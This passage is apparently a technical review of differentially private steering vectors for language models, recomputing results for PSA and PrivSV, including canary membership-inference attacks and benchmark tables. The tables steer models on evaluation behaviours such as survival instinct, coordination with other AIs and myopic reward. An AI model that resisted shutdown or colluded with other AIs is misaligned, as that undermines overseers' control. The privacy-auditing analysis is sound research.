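In a single direction the noise is small, but Llama 2's activations have 4,096 entries. Noise of 0.02 in each adds up to a vector of length

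0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28

The average of the rescaled difference vectors has length at most 1, and reaches it only if they all point in the same direction. The noise is therefore longer than the averaged vector. Even when the average has length 1, the noisy vector points about 52 degrees away from the original. If the average has length 0.5, the angle is about 69 degrees.

The vector can still work after noise is added because the noise is rarely concentrated in any one direction. The vector's component along the behaviour's direction barely changes, and the rest of the noise is spread over thousands of directions, most of which probably have little effect on the behaviour. Whether they also have little effect on the text in general needs to be tested.

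### What the noise costs in steering

Goel and colleagues tested PSA on four models, comparing it with ordinary averaging, a principal-component method, and the unsteered model. On multiple-choice questions, they found that PSA came close to ordinary averaging and consistently beat the unsteered model for Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, which each have about 7 billion parameters. They do not make that claim for the fourth model, Gemma 2, which has 2 billion parameters.

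They also had GPT-4 rate Llama 2's free-form answers from 0 to 10 by how strongly each showed the intended behaviour.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Ordinary average | PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.45 | 1.57 | 1.47 |
| Hallucination | 3.92 | 4.04 | 3.94 |
| Refusal | 7.86 | 7.98 | 7.88 |
| Survival instinct | 6.12 | 6.50 | 5.92 |
| Myopic reward | 1.86 | 2.22 | 3.56 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
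| Corrigibility | 4.74 | 4.94 | 5.42 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that PSA produces text of almost the same quality as ordinary steering, but PSA lost most of steering's effect on sycophancy. The unsteered model scored 1.45, ordinary steering raised the score to 1.57, and PSA raised it only to 1.47. PSA also lost most of the effect on hallucination and refusal. For survival instinct, which in this test means accepting being switched off, PSA scored below the unsteered model.

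These scores are weak evidence about how much adding noise for privacy weakens steering, because ordinary steering had so little effect to begin with. The table gives no error ranges, and a difference of 0.1 on a ten-point scale could easily be chance.

The multiple-choice results show larger effects. Goel and colleagues measured how often Llama 2 chose the answer that showed the behaviour (its accuracy) at four noise levels. Subtracting the unsteered accuracy, which they report in a separate experiment, gives the gain from steering in percentage points.

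| Behaviour | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.04 | σ = 0.06 | σ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +2.8 | +1.1 | −4.0 | −5.0 |
| Hallucination | +2.7 | +1.4 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Refusal | +3.7 | +3.3 | +2.1 | +0.3 |
| Survival instinct | +4.2 | +1.5 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| Myopic reward | +0.1 | −0.2 | −3.9 | −4.7 |
| Coordination with other AIs | +6.5 | +10.3 | +10.1 | +5.6 |
| Corrigibility | +8.7 | +6.3 | +5.7 | +1.7 |

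At σ = 0.02, all seven behaviours show some gain over no steering, though the gain for myopic reward is negligible. At σ = 0.06, three of them do worse than with no steering. More noise also makes the generated text worse. When asked for the capital of France, the model steered with the sycophancy vector answered correctly at σ = 0.02, but at σ = 0.06 it replied with a list of further questions about the country's currency, language, population and area.

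The corrigibility set has the fewest pairs and the weakest privacy guarantee, but it can tolerate more noise than most. Doubling σ to 0.04 would halve its noise ratio to 0.39, well within the reasonable range, and still leave a gain of 6.3 points. Goel and colleagues used the same σ for every dataset, which gave the small sets much less protection than the large ones. An owner could instead use the same noise ratio for every dataset and calculate σ from the number of pairs.

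### Clipping, strength and the cases where PSA did better

PSA beat ordinary averaging for refusal and corrigibility on the multiple-choice questions, and for myopic reward and corrigibility in the GPT-4 ratings. Goel and colleagues suggest that the noise changes the vector's direction only slightly, and that the change may happen to be an improvement. They cite earlier work in which adding noise during instruction tuning improved a model.

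The first part of this explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that the noise turns the whole vector by at least 52 degrees in Llama 2. Their own tests also give little support to the second part. When they ran PSA with a clip length of 10, adding noise barely changed the accuracy for corrigibility (91.4% without noise, 91.5% with it) and slightly lowered it for refusal (74.2% without, 72.5% with).

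PSA differs from ordinary averaging in two further ways, and either could explain the better scores. Clipping reduces the influence of the longest difference vectors, which may come from atypical questions. Dividing by the clip length C also shortens the vector. When C is 10, PSA's vector before noise is a tenth as long as the average of the clipped differences, so PSA steers more weakly than ordinary averaging when both use λ = 1. Weaker steering could help where the ordinary vector steers too strongly, and it could also explain part of the lost effect in the sycophancy ratings.

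In the tests without noise, raising the clip length C from 10 to 25 lowered accuracy for all seven behaviours, by between 1.4 and 4.1 points. A longer clip length distorts the average less, which by itself should have improved accuracy. Goel and colleagues attribute the decline to the division by C, which weakens the steering. With noise of 0.02, raising the clip length does further harm, because the signal shrinks while the noise stays the same.

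An owner can restore the strength by raising λ. This is post-processing, so it causes no additional privacy loss, but it multiplies the noise by the same factor. To compare the two methods fairly, a tester would have to choose the best λ for each separately, using public data.

### Other effects on the model

Goel and colleagues also tested Llama 2's general knowledge with MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 subjects. They measured the average probability the model gave to the correct answer, which was 63.6% without steering. PSA scored between 0.3 and 1.2 points below ordinary steering for every behaviour. The refusal vector caused the largest drop, to 58.3% with PSA and 59.5% with ordinary steering. At this noise level, the choice of behaviour affects general ability more than the noise does.

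The noise seems to do less harm in larger models. In tests of the refusal behaviour on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the gap between PSA and ordinary averaging narrowed as the models grew. This happened even though larger models have more entries per activation, so the same σ produces a longer noise vector. Goel and colleagues suspect that larger models have already learned the behaviours and depend less on the details of the examples. If so, the result may not carry over to a hospital, whose examples are valuable because the model hasn't learned its doctors' preferences.

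Banayeeanzade and colleagues offer some evidence on that point, because they steer with information that the model lacks. They derived vectors from 500 private texts per class, at four layers and with a clip length of 5.5, and used them to generate synthetic film reviews. They measured similarity to real reviews with MAUVE, on which the real data scored 89.3. With two example reviews in the prompt but no private vectors, the synthetic reviews scored 28.6. Adding the vectors raised this to 67.8 at a total ε of 3, and to 72.3 at 5. Variety helps in their task, and noise may increase it; for restaurant and shop reviews, the score was higher at ε = 3 than at 5. Still, a gain of 39 points is much stronger evidence that a noisy average can remain useful than differences of a tenth of a point in sycophancy ratings.

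### Removing noise without losing privacy

The owner can also try to clean the vector after adding the noise, since post-processing doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Balle and Wang recommend this for high-dimensional data. If the owner knows only that the true average has length at most 1, the simplest method is to shrink the noisy vector. With σ = 0.02 and 4,096 entries, multiplying it by 0.38 reduces the worst-case squared error from 1.64 to 0.62.

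This doesn't help steering, because it changes only the vector's length, which the owner can already adjust through λ. Methods that treat entries differently are more promising. If most of the signal lies in a few entries, setting the small ones to zero removes much of the noise and little of the signal. Nobody appears to have tested this on PSA's vectors, and it would fail if the behaviour were spread evenly over the entries. Yang and colleagues instead try to reduce the amount of noise needed.

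## Detecting an example from generated text

The noise ratio limits how well any attack on a single record can do, even with full access to the vector. Goel and colleagues also tested one attack that uses only text from the steered model. It was nearly always right when no noise was added. Noise made it less accurate, but it still did much better than the stated amount of noise should allow, so some detail of the experiment probably differs from its description.

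### Why loss is a poor signal here

Most membership tests on language models rely on loss, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was one of them. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang et al., 2025) uses the simplest version, which classifies a text as a training example if its loss is below a threshold.

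Steering neither trains the model on the examples nor puts them in its prompt. The vector may lower the loss on texts that show the target behaviour, but it does so whether or not those texts were among the examples. Goel and colleagues therefore expect loss-based attacks to be less effective against steering, though they report no comparison. An attacker who sees only generated text can't compute the loss anyway.

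Text-only attacks exist for trained models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes one that gives the model the beginning of a candidate text, samples many continuations and looks for the candidate's wording in them. It matched or beat some of the best attacks that use the model's internals, and it tended to improve with more samples. However, it relies on memorization in the model's weights. Goel and colleagues instead plant an example whose effect should be easy to spot in the model's answers.

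### The canary game

Each canary pairs an anchor word in the prompt with a target word in the wanted answer. In the published example, the anchor is "Vessel", the question is where Velora is, and the possible answers are Vastraa and Vellith. All three places are fictional. The canary words have six or seven letters and begin with the same letter, which limits the model's bias toward either target.

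In each trial, the researchers draw an anchor and two targets, and flip a coin to decide which target to plant. They add the resulting canary to ordinary examples from the hallucination dataset and derive a steering vector from the full set. The steered model then generates 100 answers to a prompt containing the anchor, at a temperature of 0.8 so that the answers vary. The attacker counts how many answers contain the first target. If the count is above 40 for Llama 2, or above 70 for Qwen 2.5, the attacker declares that the first target was in the set. In a false positive, the set contained the second target instead.

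The coin flip strengthens the design because members and non-members come from the same random draw. Panda and colleagues point out that many attacks on language models seemed to work only because the two groups came from different sources.

The game is easier than finding out whether a patient's record is in a hospital's set, because the attacker knows that one of two examples is present and only has to identify which. It resembles the case where the employer knows that the hospital used a patient's record and wants to learn which treatment the doctors chose. If the two examples differ only in which answer is wanted and which is unwanted, their difference vectors are exact opposites, which is the largest change a single record can make.

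The anchor's contribution is less clear. A model trained on the canary could learn to output "Vastraa" when the prompt contains "Vessel". A steering vector adds the same numbers whether or not "Vessel" is in the prompt, so it can't store such a rule in the same way. It could make "Vastraa" more likely in general, and the later layers might amplify this effect more in some prompts than in others. Goel and colleagues don't report a test without the anchor.

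### Error rates and the empirical ε

The published results come from 1,000 trials. The last column recomputes the empirical ε from the printed error rates.

| Model | Steering | FPR | FNR | Printed ε | Recomputed ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Ordinary average | 4% | 1.8% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | PSA | 10% | 19% | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary average | 2% | 0.5% | 6.0 | 5.3 |
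| Qwen 2.5 7B | PSA | 9% | 50% | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The empirical ε is the smallest ε that permits the observed error rates under the two inequalities of differential privacy:

ε = max( ln[(1 − δ − FPR)/FNR], ln[(1 − δ − FNR)/FPR] )

For Llama 2 with noise, the first expression is ln(0.90/0.19), or 1.6, and the second is ln(0.81/0.10), or 2.1. The empirical ε is the larger of the two, 2.1, but the table lists 0.6. Setting δ to 0.001 instead of zero does not change any of the recomputed values at this precision.

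A calculation error could explain the 0.6. The first expression alone gives 1.6 for Llama 2 with noise and 0.6 for Qwen with noise, which are the two printed values swapped. This explanation would require two mistakes, using only one expression and swapping the rows, and it would not explain Qwen's 6.0. Yang and colleagues, who later reused the attack, reprint Qwen's 1.6 without comment.

The correction matters because Goel and colleagues conclude from the low values that the theoretical bounds are conservative and the examples are better protected in practice. For Llama 2, the recomputed 2.1 is slightly above the theoretical 2.0 in the same row.

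Even a correct value of 0.6 would not have supported that conclusion, because an attack gives only a lower bound on leakage, and a better attack might find more. Panda and colleagues show that the measured leakage also depends heavily on the choice of canary. On a fine-tuned model with 0.5 billion parameters, at a false positive rate of 1%, an attack found 4.2% of members with the usual random canaries and 49.6% with canaries designed to be easy to detect, although the model was no less private in the second test.

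### Sampling error and the thresholds

Goel and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the coin split the 1,000 trials about evenly, each rate is based on roughly 500 trials. The 95% intervals for Llama 2 with noise are then about 7.5% to 13% for false positives and 16% to 23% for false negatives. Using the upper end of both intervals still gives an empirical ε of 1.8.

The estimate for Qwen without noise is much less certain, because it depends on very few errors. An error rate of 0.5% in 500 trials would mean 2.5 misses, which isn't a whole number, so each rate may have been measured on its own 1,000 trials. If there were three misses in 500 trials, the interval for the false negative rate would run from 0.1% to 1.7%, and the empirical ε could be anywhere from about 4 to nearly 7.

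A footnote gives the thresholds of 40 and 70 but doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. If they chose them after seeing the results, the attack would look slightly better than it is. With 500 trials on each side, even the best threshold chosen in hindsight would be unlikely to lower either error rate by more than about 6 percentage points. A real attacker would have to set the threshold in advance, for example by deriving practice vectors from similar examples, and so would need to know roughly how the owner derived the real vector.

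A model would almost never produce an invented name like "Vastraa" on its own, so a handful of appearances in 100 answers would be strong evidence. A threshold of 40 makes sense only if the model often produces the name even when the other target is in the set. That could happen if the prompt listed both names as options, but Goel and colleagues say only that it contained the anchor.

The error rates indicate how much the canary must have changed the answers. Suppose the chance that an answer contains the first target is the same in every trial of a given kind. To match the rates without noise, that chance must be about 51% for Llama 2 when the first target is in the set and 32% when the second is. For Qwen the figures are 81% and 60%. (These are calculations for this report, not published measurements.)

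Swapping one example in 1,000 would therefore shift the answers by about 20 percentage points. By comparison, the whole PSA vector for hallucination raised Llama 2's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by only 2.7 points over no steering. The two figures measure different things, and ordinary averaging doesn't clip, so a canary with an exceptionally long difference vector could have disproportionate influence. A shift this large is still surprising, even before accounting for noise.

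### More leakage than the noise allows

A stricter check is possible when noise is added. The following figures were calculated for this report using the settings that Goel and colleagues state for the hallucination dataset: 1,000 pairs, five layers and noise with a standard deviation of 0.02.

Swapping one canary for the other moves the clipped average at each layer by at most 0.2% of the clip length, so the noise ratio across five layers is again 0.22. At a false positive rate of 10%, the best possible attack then finds a share

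Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.10) + 0.22) ≈ 14.5%

of the members, and misses at least 85%. The printed false negative rate for Llama 2 is 19%. For Qwen, a false positive rate of 9% implies at least 87% false negatives, against a printed 50%.

These limits apply to an attacker who has all five noisy vectors and knows every other example. The real attack counts words in 100 answers, which gives it less information, so it should have done even worse. Sampling error and the effect of choosing the threshold in hindsight are both much too small to explain the gap.

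The published ε of 2.0 is a rounded sum over the layers. With δ at 0.001 and a false positive rate of 10%, an ε of exactly 2.0 requires a false negative rate of at least 26%, so the Llama 2 result of 19.0% would violate the privacy guarantee. The unrounded sum is 2.09, which lowers the minimum to 19.0%, exactly the printed rate. An attack can reach that minimum only if the procedure leaks as much as the definition permits. Adding Gaussian noise to five layers leaks far less, so the attack should not have reached it.

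Other privacy tests also make the Llama 2 figure look odd. Panda and colleagues used specially designed canaries and access to the model's loss to audit a model fine-tuned with a theoretical ε of 4, and could demonstrate an ε of only about 1. They describe this as the first nontrivial result of its kind for language model training. Training is harder to audit than a single noisy average, but it would still be surprising if a word count reached the theoretical limit.

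The printed rates would be possible with fewer examples. The table shows the lowest false negative rate any attack could achieve at a false positive rate of 10%, with the same noise on five layers.

| Examples in the set | Noise ratio | Lowest possible FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 85% |
| 500 | 0.45 | 80% |
| 200 | 1.1 | 56% |
| 100 | 2.2 | 17% |
| 50 | 4.5 | 0.1% |

Reaching the Llama 2 rates requires a noise ratio of at least 2.16, which means about 103 examples or fewer. The Qwen rates require at least 1.34, which means about 167 examples or fewer. Using the less favourable ends of the confidence intervals raises the Llama 2 limit only to about 120.

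### Possible explanations

The attack may have used a smaller set. Goel and colleagues say they inserted one canary among benign examples from the dataset, but neither they nor Yang and colleagues, who adopt the same settings, say how many examples they used. The instructions that Goel and colleagues published with their code, which they call a condensed version of what they used, cover only the main steering experiments. If the set had 100 examples, the theoretical ε of 2.0 in the table would not apply. The method used to calculate that figure would give about 18, and the exact condition would give about 7 at δ = 0.01.

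The noise may have been smaller relative to the difference vectors than the paper states. With 1,000 examples, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.002, a tenth of the stated value, to produce the Llama 2 rates. Clipping the difference vectors without then dividing them by the clip length would have a similar effect. With a clip length of 10, the smallest in the paper's clipping tests, the noise ratio would rise to 2.2, just enough to produce the Llama 2 result.

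The researchers may have drawn the noise once and reused it in every trial. The noise would then shift every vector by the same amount and would not hide the difference between the two canaries. Nor would the error rates be subject to the privacy limit, which holds only when each trial has its own random noise. Repeating the canary would also strengthen the signal, and about ten copies in 1,000 would be enough, but the paper describes inserting only one.

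The attack may also have detected something other than the vector. For example, if the prompt listed the planted answer first and the model tended to choose the first option, the count would depend on the coin flip even without steering. The error rates could also be misprinted, as the empirical ε probably is.

A smaller set or a revealing prompt would also help explain why one canary had such a large effect without noise, whereas weaker or reused noise would not. That is a reason to check the set size and the prompt first, but it doesn't rule out weaker or reused noise.

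Unless the prompt revealed the answer, the results without noise show that generated text can reveal which of two examples went into a vector, at least for some number of examples. Adding noise made the attack less reliable. The sum of its two error rates rose from 5.8% to 29% for Llama 2 and from 2.5% to 59% for Qwen, compared with 100% for blind guessing. But without knowing how many examples went into each vector, a hospital with 1,000 records can't use these results to judge how exposed its patients are.

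### A decisive replication

The most informative change would be to vary the number of examples while keeping everything else fixed. With 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 examples, a correct implementation should never leak more than the limits in the table allow, apart from sampling error. Panda and colleagues note that finding more leakage than the theory permits can expose errors in the code. If the attack achieved 19% false negatives only with about 100 examples, the size of the set would probably explain it, but the same result with 1,000 examples would have another cause.

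Each trial should use a new draw of noise, and a second run should reuse one draw across trials to measure how much that helps the attacker. Researchers should choose the threshold on one group of trials and report error rates on another, preferably for every threshold.

An unsteered control (λ = 0) would show whether the prompt itself reveals the coin flip. If it doesn't, the first target should appear equally often whichever way the coin lands. A vector derived without either canary would show the model's ordinary preference between the two names under steering, and a prompt without the anchor would show whether the anchor has any effect. These controls are easy to include. One memorization-audit tool on PyPI, the public Python package index, reports negative controls in every run, along with Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals, which suit small error counts.

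The experiment also needs natural examples, because patients' records don't contain place names invented for the test. A researcher could take real questions from the dataset, use half of them to derive the vector, and prompt the steered model with the beginning of each question. The *N-Gram Coverage* approach would then score each question by looking for the rest of its text in many samples. Steering probably leaves much weaker traces of such text than training does, so the attack might find nothing.

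Even if the test fails on natural examples, some records may still be detectable. In *OptiFluence*, canaries optimised for detectability exposed leakage in image models that hand-made ones could miss. For an averaged vector, a researcher could also run the test on examples whose difference vectors lie unusually far from the rest.

These trials would take little compute. The researcher can compute the ordinary examples' difference vectors once and store them, so each trial needs only the canary's activations, new noise and a batch of short answers. At 100 answers per trial, 1,000 trials take 100,000 answers for each setting. Detecting small effects would take more answers per trial. With 100 answers, chance alone moves the target's share by about 5 percentage points, and detecting a one-point shift with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 answers from the same vector.

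## Private methods for trained, compressed and multimodal vectors

PSA can hide one record among a thousand because each record adds a single term to an average, and clipping limits the length of that term. Many vectors don't have this form, because developers train them or derive them from activations that depend on several private examples at once. Two papers from 2026 propose ways to protect such vectors, and both report good accuracy under noise that looks large enough to mask the private signal.

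### Why clipping doesn't protect a trained vector

In training, each pair contributes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the vector would most improve the model's answers to that pair. If the hospital swaps one patient's record for another, the first step that uses the record produces a different vector. Because each gradient depends on the vector's current value, this changes the later steps too, including those that use other patients' records. The final vector therefore has no term that belongs to that patient alone and could be clipped, so PSA's bound of 2/n does not apply.

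The hospital could clip the finished vector to length C and then add noise. Without a better bound, it would have to assume that one record could reverse the vector, a change of 2C, compared with 2C/n for an average of n pairs. At a noise ratio of 0.5, the noise would need a standard deviation of 4C in every direction, which is four times the vector's maximum length. For an average of 1,000 pairs, the standard deviation would be only 0.004C.

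The usual remedy is to add noise during training with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (Nishikawa, Takakura and Hasegawa, 2026) describes an algorithm that, at each step, draws a random batch of examples, clips each example's gradient, adds Gaussian noise to the sum and updates the parameters. The noise must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps, and its total length also grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The second effect is large for a whole model but much smaller for a steering vector. At the same noise per parameter, the noise added to a vector with 4,096 entries is about 1,300 times shorter than the noise added to a model with 7 billion parameters.

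Researchers already use DP-SGD to train soft prompts, which are vectors that a developer places in front of the user's text. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) describes this method, and *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) lists it alongside private training of whole models and of small add-on matrices. Nobody appears to have published a way to train steering vectors with DP-SGD, although it would be the most direct solution.

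### Compressing the vector before adding noise

Yang and colleagues designed PrivSV to work on a finished vector, however the developer made it. It compresses the vector to 64 numbers with a small network (the encoder), adds noise to those numbers, and expands them back to full size with a second network (the decoder). Finally, it mixes in a reference vector derived from synthetic examples.

The compression matters because this kind of noise gets longer with every additional entry. It has a random direction and a random length, and for m entries the length averages m/ε. The experiments use layers 15 to 20, which in Mistral 7B makes a combined vector of 6 × 4,096 = 24,576 entries. At ε = 2, the expected length of the noise is

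24,576 / 2 = 12,288 without compression

64 / 2 = 32 with compression

If the steering vector had a length of 10 at each layer, its total length would be about 24, so the uncompressed noise would be 500 times as long. Consistent with this estimate, when Yang and colleagues added the noise directly to the full vector, accuracy on two-option questions fell close to chance, between 44% and 56%, for every behaviour on Mistral and Qwen 2.5.

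To train the encoder and decoder, Yang and colleagues pass private steering vectors through them and add the results to a language model's activations. They then adjust the two networks to make the model more likely to give the labelled answers to questions from a public corpus. The language model itself stays unchanged.

### A guarantee that depends on distance

The ε in PrivSV belongs to a different definition of privacy, called metric local differential privacy. "Local" means that each owner adds noise to their own vector before sending it to anyone. For any two steering vectors x and x′ and any output y, the procedure M must satisfy

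Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = y]

where d is the distance between the two vectors. Ordinary local privacy is the special case in which all different inputs count as 1 apart, as *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) explains. It makes every input hard to tell from every other, which can leave the output nearly useless. The metric version requires this only of similar inputs.

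| Distance between two vectors | Largest ratio of probabilities at ε = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 485 million |

PSA's ε = 2 limits the effect of replacing any record with any other, but PrivSV's ε = 2 gives no such limit until we know how far a record can move the steering vector. Suppose the vector is an average over 1,000 pairs, and no difference vector is longer than 10 at any of the six layers. Replacing a pair then moves the combined vector by at most √6 × 20/1,000, or 0.049. Multiplying this by ε gives an exponent of about 0.1, which would be stronger protection than PSA gave in its published experiments.

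But PrivSV doesn't clip the difference vectors, so a patient with an unusual record can move the average further and gets a weaker guarantee. *Metric Differential Privacy at the User-Level Via the Earth Mover's Distance* (2024) notes that ordinary differential privacy may protect people better when their records differ greatly, and gives medical data as an example. PrivSV also accepts trained vectors, but nobody knows how far one record can move a trained vector. An owner who wants to give individual patients a guarantee needs a limit on that movement, which PSA gets by clipping.

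The value of ε also depends on the units. Multiplying every entry of the vector by 10 multiplies every distance by 10, so the same noise gives a guarantee ten times weaker in ε. Hu, Nguyen and Rahimian (2026), in *Matching Under Metric Privacy*, therefore rescale each dataset to a standard size before applying noise, and state their guarantees for the rescaled data. Yang and colleagues do not report rescaling their data.

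### What the encoder does to the guarantee

The calculation above assumes that the noise is added to the steering vector itself, but PrivSV adds it to the 64-number code. If the encoder turns two vectors 0.05 apart into codes 5 apart, their exponent is 10 instead of 0.1. Hu and colleagues prove that if a map stretches distances by a factor of up to L, the noise has to be L times as large to keep the original guarantee. Yang and colleagues neither limit the stretching nor correct for it.

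Training could well encourage stretching, because the encoder learns while noise of a fixed size disturbs its codes, and codes that are farther apart are easier to distinguish despite the noise. The stated training objective doesn't penalise large codes.

Clipping would remove this problem. Nishikawa and colleagues use a similar design to produce parameters for image generators. Their encoder turns each private example into a short code. The algorithm clips every code to length at most C, averages the codes, adds Gaussian noise once and passes the result to a decoder. Replacing one of the n examples can then move the average by at most 2C/n, however much the encoder stretches distances, so the method provides ordinary differential privacy. With 128 private images, ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001, it produced better images than DP-SGD, and the same design could produce steering vectors.

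Clipping PrivSV's code for the whole vector would leave much less signal relative to the noise. The clip length would have to be 0.5 to give any two vectors the protection that ordinary local privacy guarantees at ε = 2. The noise has a standard deviation of about 4 in each of the 64 directions, which is eight times that length.

The encoder and decoder could also leak information, because Yang and colleagues train them on the private vectors. Nishikawa and colleagues train theirs only on public data, so their method uses the private examples only once. For PrivSV, Yang and colleagues state that k training passes over the vectors give a total privacy loss of up to kε, but they count only ε in their final privacy analysis. They don't report the number of passes. With ε = 2, ten passes would give a total of up to 20.

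Even kε may be too low. The update to the encoder's weights depends on the input vector before noise is added. The trained encoder can therefore retain information about the private vectors without that information having passed through the noise, and this can affect what it later sends to the decoder.

### Blending in synthetic examples

Noise changes the direction of the vector, and PrivSV tries to correct this with a reference vector. GPT-4 writes synthetic examples with the same format, topics and style as the real ones. In the published illustration, the real question introduces Alex Nguyen, a 38-year-old PhD candidate, and asks for agreement with a claim about private firms. The synthetic one asks whether an AI should support a user's belief that conflicts with well-known facts. The final vector is

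α × (noisy vector) + (1 − α) × (reference vector)

Yang and colleagues choose α by minimising a sum of two errors. For the first, they use the mean squared length of the noise, (m′² + m′)/ε², where m′ is the size of the code. They set the second, the error from relying on the reference, to mε², on the grounds that it should grow with the size m of the full vector and with ε². This gives

α = mε⁴ / (mε⁴ + m′² + m′)

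The second error is assumed, so the resulting α is optimal only if the assumption holds. It doesn't depend on the quality of the synthetic examples or the length of either vector. For 24,576 entries and a code of 64, α is 0.27 at ε = 0.5, 0.86 at ε = 1 and 0.99 at ε = 2.

In the main experiments, at ε = 2, the reference vector therefore gets a weight of only about 1%. Yet the full method reached 97.9% accuracy for refusal on Mistral, compared with 85.4% without the reference, possibly because the reference in the published formula consists of raw activations. These usually have much larger norms than the difference between two activations, so even a 1% weight could have an effect. A version with a fixed α of 0.2, which gives the reference a weight of 80%, scored 95.9%.

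The synthetic examples can also leak information that ε does not cover. Yang and colleagues say the service provider can supply the templates for these examples, which would be safe. But in their overview they write that the method extracts structural features from the raw data, and these features include topics. A laboratory that asked an outside model for synthetic questions about its secret pathogen would disclose the pathogen before computing a vector.

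### Where the accuracy comes from

The table gives the accuracy on multiple-choice questions for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Plain average | PSA | PrivSV without noise | PrivSV, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70.6% | 70.4% | 69.5% | 72.6% | 75.5% |
| Hallucination | 32.4% | 32.8% | 35.8% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| Refusal | 89.2% | 89.6% | 62.3% | 90.0% | 94.0% |
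| Corrigibility | 67.3% | 76.1% | 72.5% | 94.7% | 97.6% |
| Coordination with other AIs | 9.5% | 9.0% | 11.9% | 86.9% | 87.9% |
| Survival instinct | 51.0% | 51.8% | 52.5% | 86.0% | 75.9% |
| Myopic reward | 59.0% | 59.8% | 59.6% | 67.3% | 80.3% |

PrivSV beats PSA for every behaviour on this model. On Mistral it beats PSA for six of the seven behaviours, but for sycophancy it reaches only 55.6%, well below the unsteered model's 70.3%.

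The comparison may understate what PSA can do. PSA scored below the unsteered model in 5 of 14 cases across the two models, whereas Goel and colleagues found that it consistently improved on no steering on both models. Yang and colleagues don't give the clip length or steering strength they used for PSA.

For hallucination, the plain average of the private examples improved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Passing the same average through the encoder and decoder without noise raised the improvement to 65.6 points. Compression cannot add information about the private examples, so most of the improvement must come from training the two networks on labelled questions. Yang and colleagues say that the public corpus mirrors the target task and that they derived it from Wikipedia, but they don't explain how Wikipedia text became labelled questions about behaviours such as hallucination.

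A decoder can learn to produce nearly the same useful vector whatever code it receives. The noise would then do little harm, because the decoder doesn't need anything in the code. The final vector wouldn't expose the private examples, except through any trace they left in the networks' weights. But the private examples would also be unnecessary, because the owner could train a vector on the public questions and publish it without noise.

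The test is to replace the private steering vector with a random vector of the same length. A researcher should train the encoder and decoder from the start on random vectors, since networks trained on the private ones may already encode information from them. If accuracy for hallucination stayed near 96%, the private examples would have contributed almost nothing, whereas a fall towards 32% would mean that the decoder depends on information from the code. Feeding the vector for one behaviour into a system trained for another would be a useful second check.

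The published results only hint at whether the decoder draws anything useful from the private vector. Accuracy for coordination and survival instinct generally rose between ε = 1 and ε = 3, so noise in the code affects the result, but a decoder can react to noise without using the vector's information. Noise improved accuracy for five of the seven behaviours in the table. It raised accuracy for myopic reward by 13 points, which is hard to explain if the noise mainly removes useful information.

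Yang and colleagues also varied the size of the code on Mistral and concluded that 64 numbers work best. For survival instinct at that size, they list 97.9% with noise and 96.7% without. Their main results give 83.9% and 88.1% for the same setting, and the higher figures are identical to those for refusal, so they look like a copying error. If 83.9% is correct, a code of 64 numbers does only slightly better under noise than a code of 4, which scored 82.7%. For coordination, 16 numbers did as well as 64.

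The gains were much smaller in free text. GPT-4 rated refusal at 7.88 out of 10 without steering and 7.99 with PrivSV, while its rating for survival instinct rose from 5.92 to 6.86. Training optimized the networks to make the labelled answer more probable, which may improve multiple-choice scores more than ordinary replies.

A hospital that wants a model to follow its doctors' preferences should care most about the random-vector test, because no public corpus contains those preferences. The experiments also don't test PrivSV on trained vectors, although Yang and colleagues present it as a solution for them. They protected only vectors that they had computed by plain averaging.

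### The canary attack on PrivSV

Yang and colleagues ran their version of the canary attack on Qwen 2.5 with the hallucination data. Their version compares a set containing the canary with a clean one.

| Method | FPR | FNR | Printed ε | Recomputed ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivSV without noise | 5% | 25% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| PSA | 9% | 50% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| PrivSV | 29% | 18% | 1.0 | 1.4 |

For PrivSV, the two expressions used to calculate the empirical ε are ln(0.71/0.18) ≈ 1.4 and ln(0.82/0.29) ≈ 1.0. The published table gives the smaller value instead of the larger. With the larger value, PrivSV still has the lowest empirical ε, but its lead over PSA shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3. With about 500 trials on each side, a difference of 0.3 could be due to chance.

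Other measures favour PSA. The attack's two error rates add up to 59% against PSA and 47% against PrivSV, compared with 100% for blind guessing. Yang and colleagues argue that PrivSV's high false positive rate undermines the attacker's confidence. But that rate also depends on the attack's threshold, and they kept the settings used by Goel and colleagues. If PrivSV makes the canary's word more common whether or not the canary is present, a higher threshold would reduce false positives but increase misses. Determining which method leaks less would require error rates at every threshold.

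Compression alone seems to hide part of the canary. On the same model, Goel and colleagues' attack had error rates of 2% and 0.5% against a plain average, and 5% and 25% against PrivSV without noise.

For PrivSV, the limit on the attack's empirical ε is twice the distance between the vectors with and without the canary, multiplied by the factor by which the encoder stretches distances. The theoretical ε of 2.0 that the published table lists for both private methods is not this limit. An empirical ε of 1.4 requires the distance times the stretching factor to be at least 0.7. For 1,000 pairs with difference vectors no longer than 10 per layer, the encoder would have to stretch distances about 14-fold. A smaller set or a canary with an unusually long difference vector would need less stretching. This calculation ignores any leak through the networks' weights.

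### Private vectors from images and text

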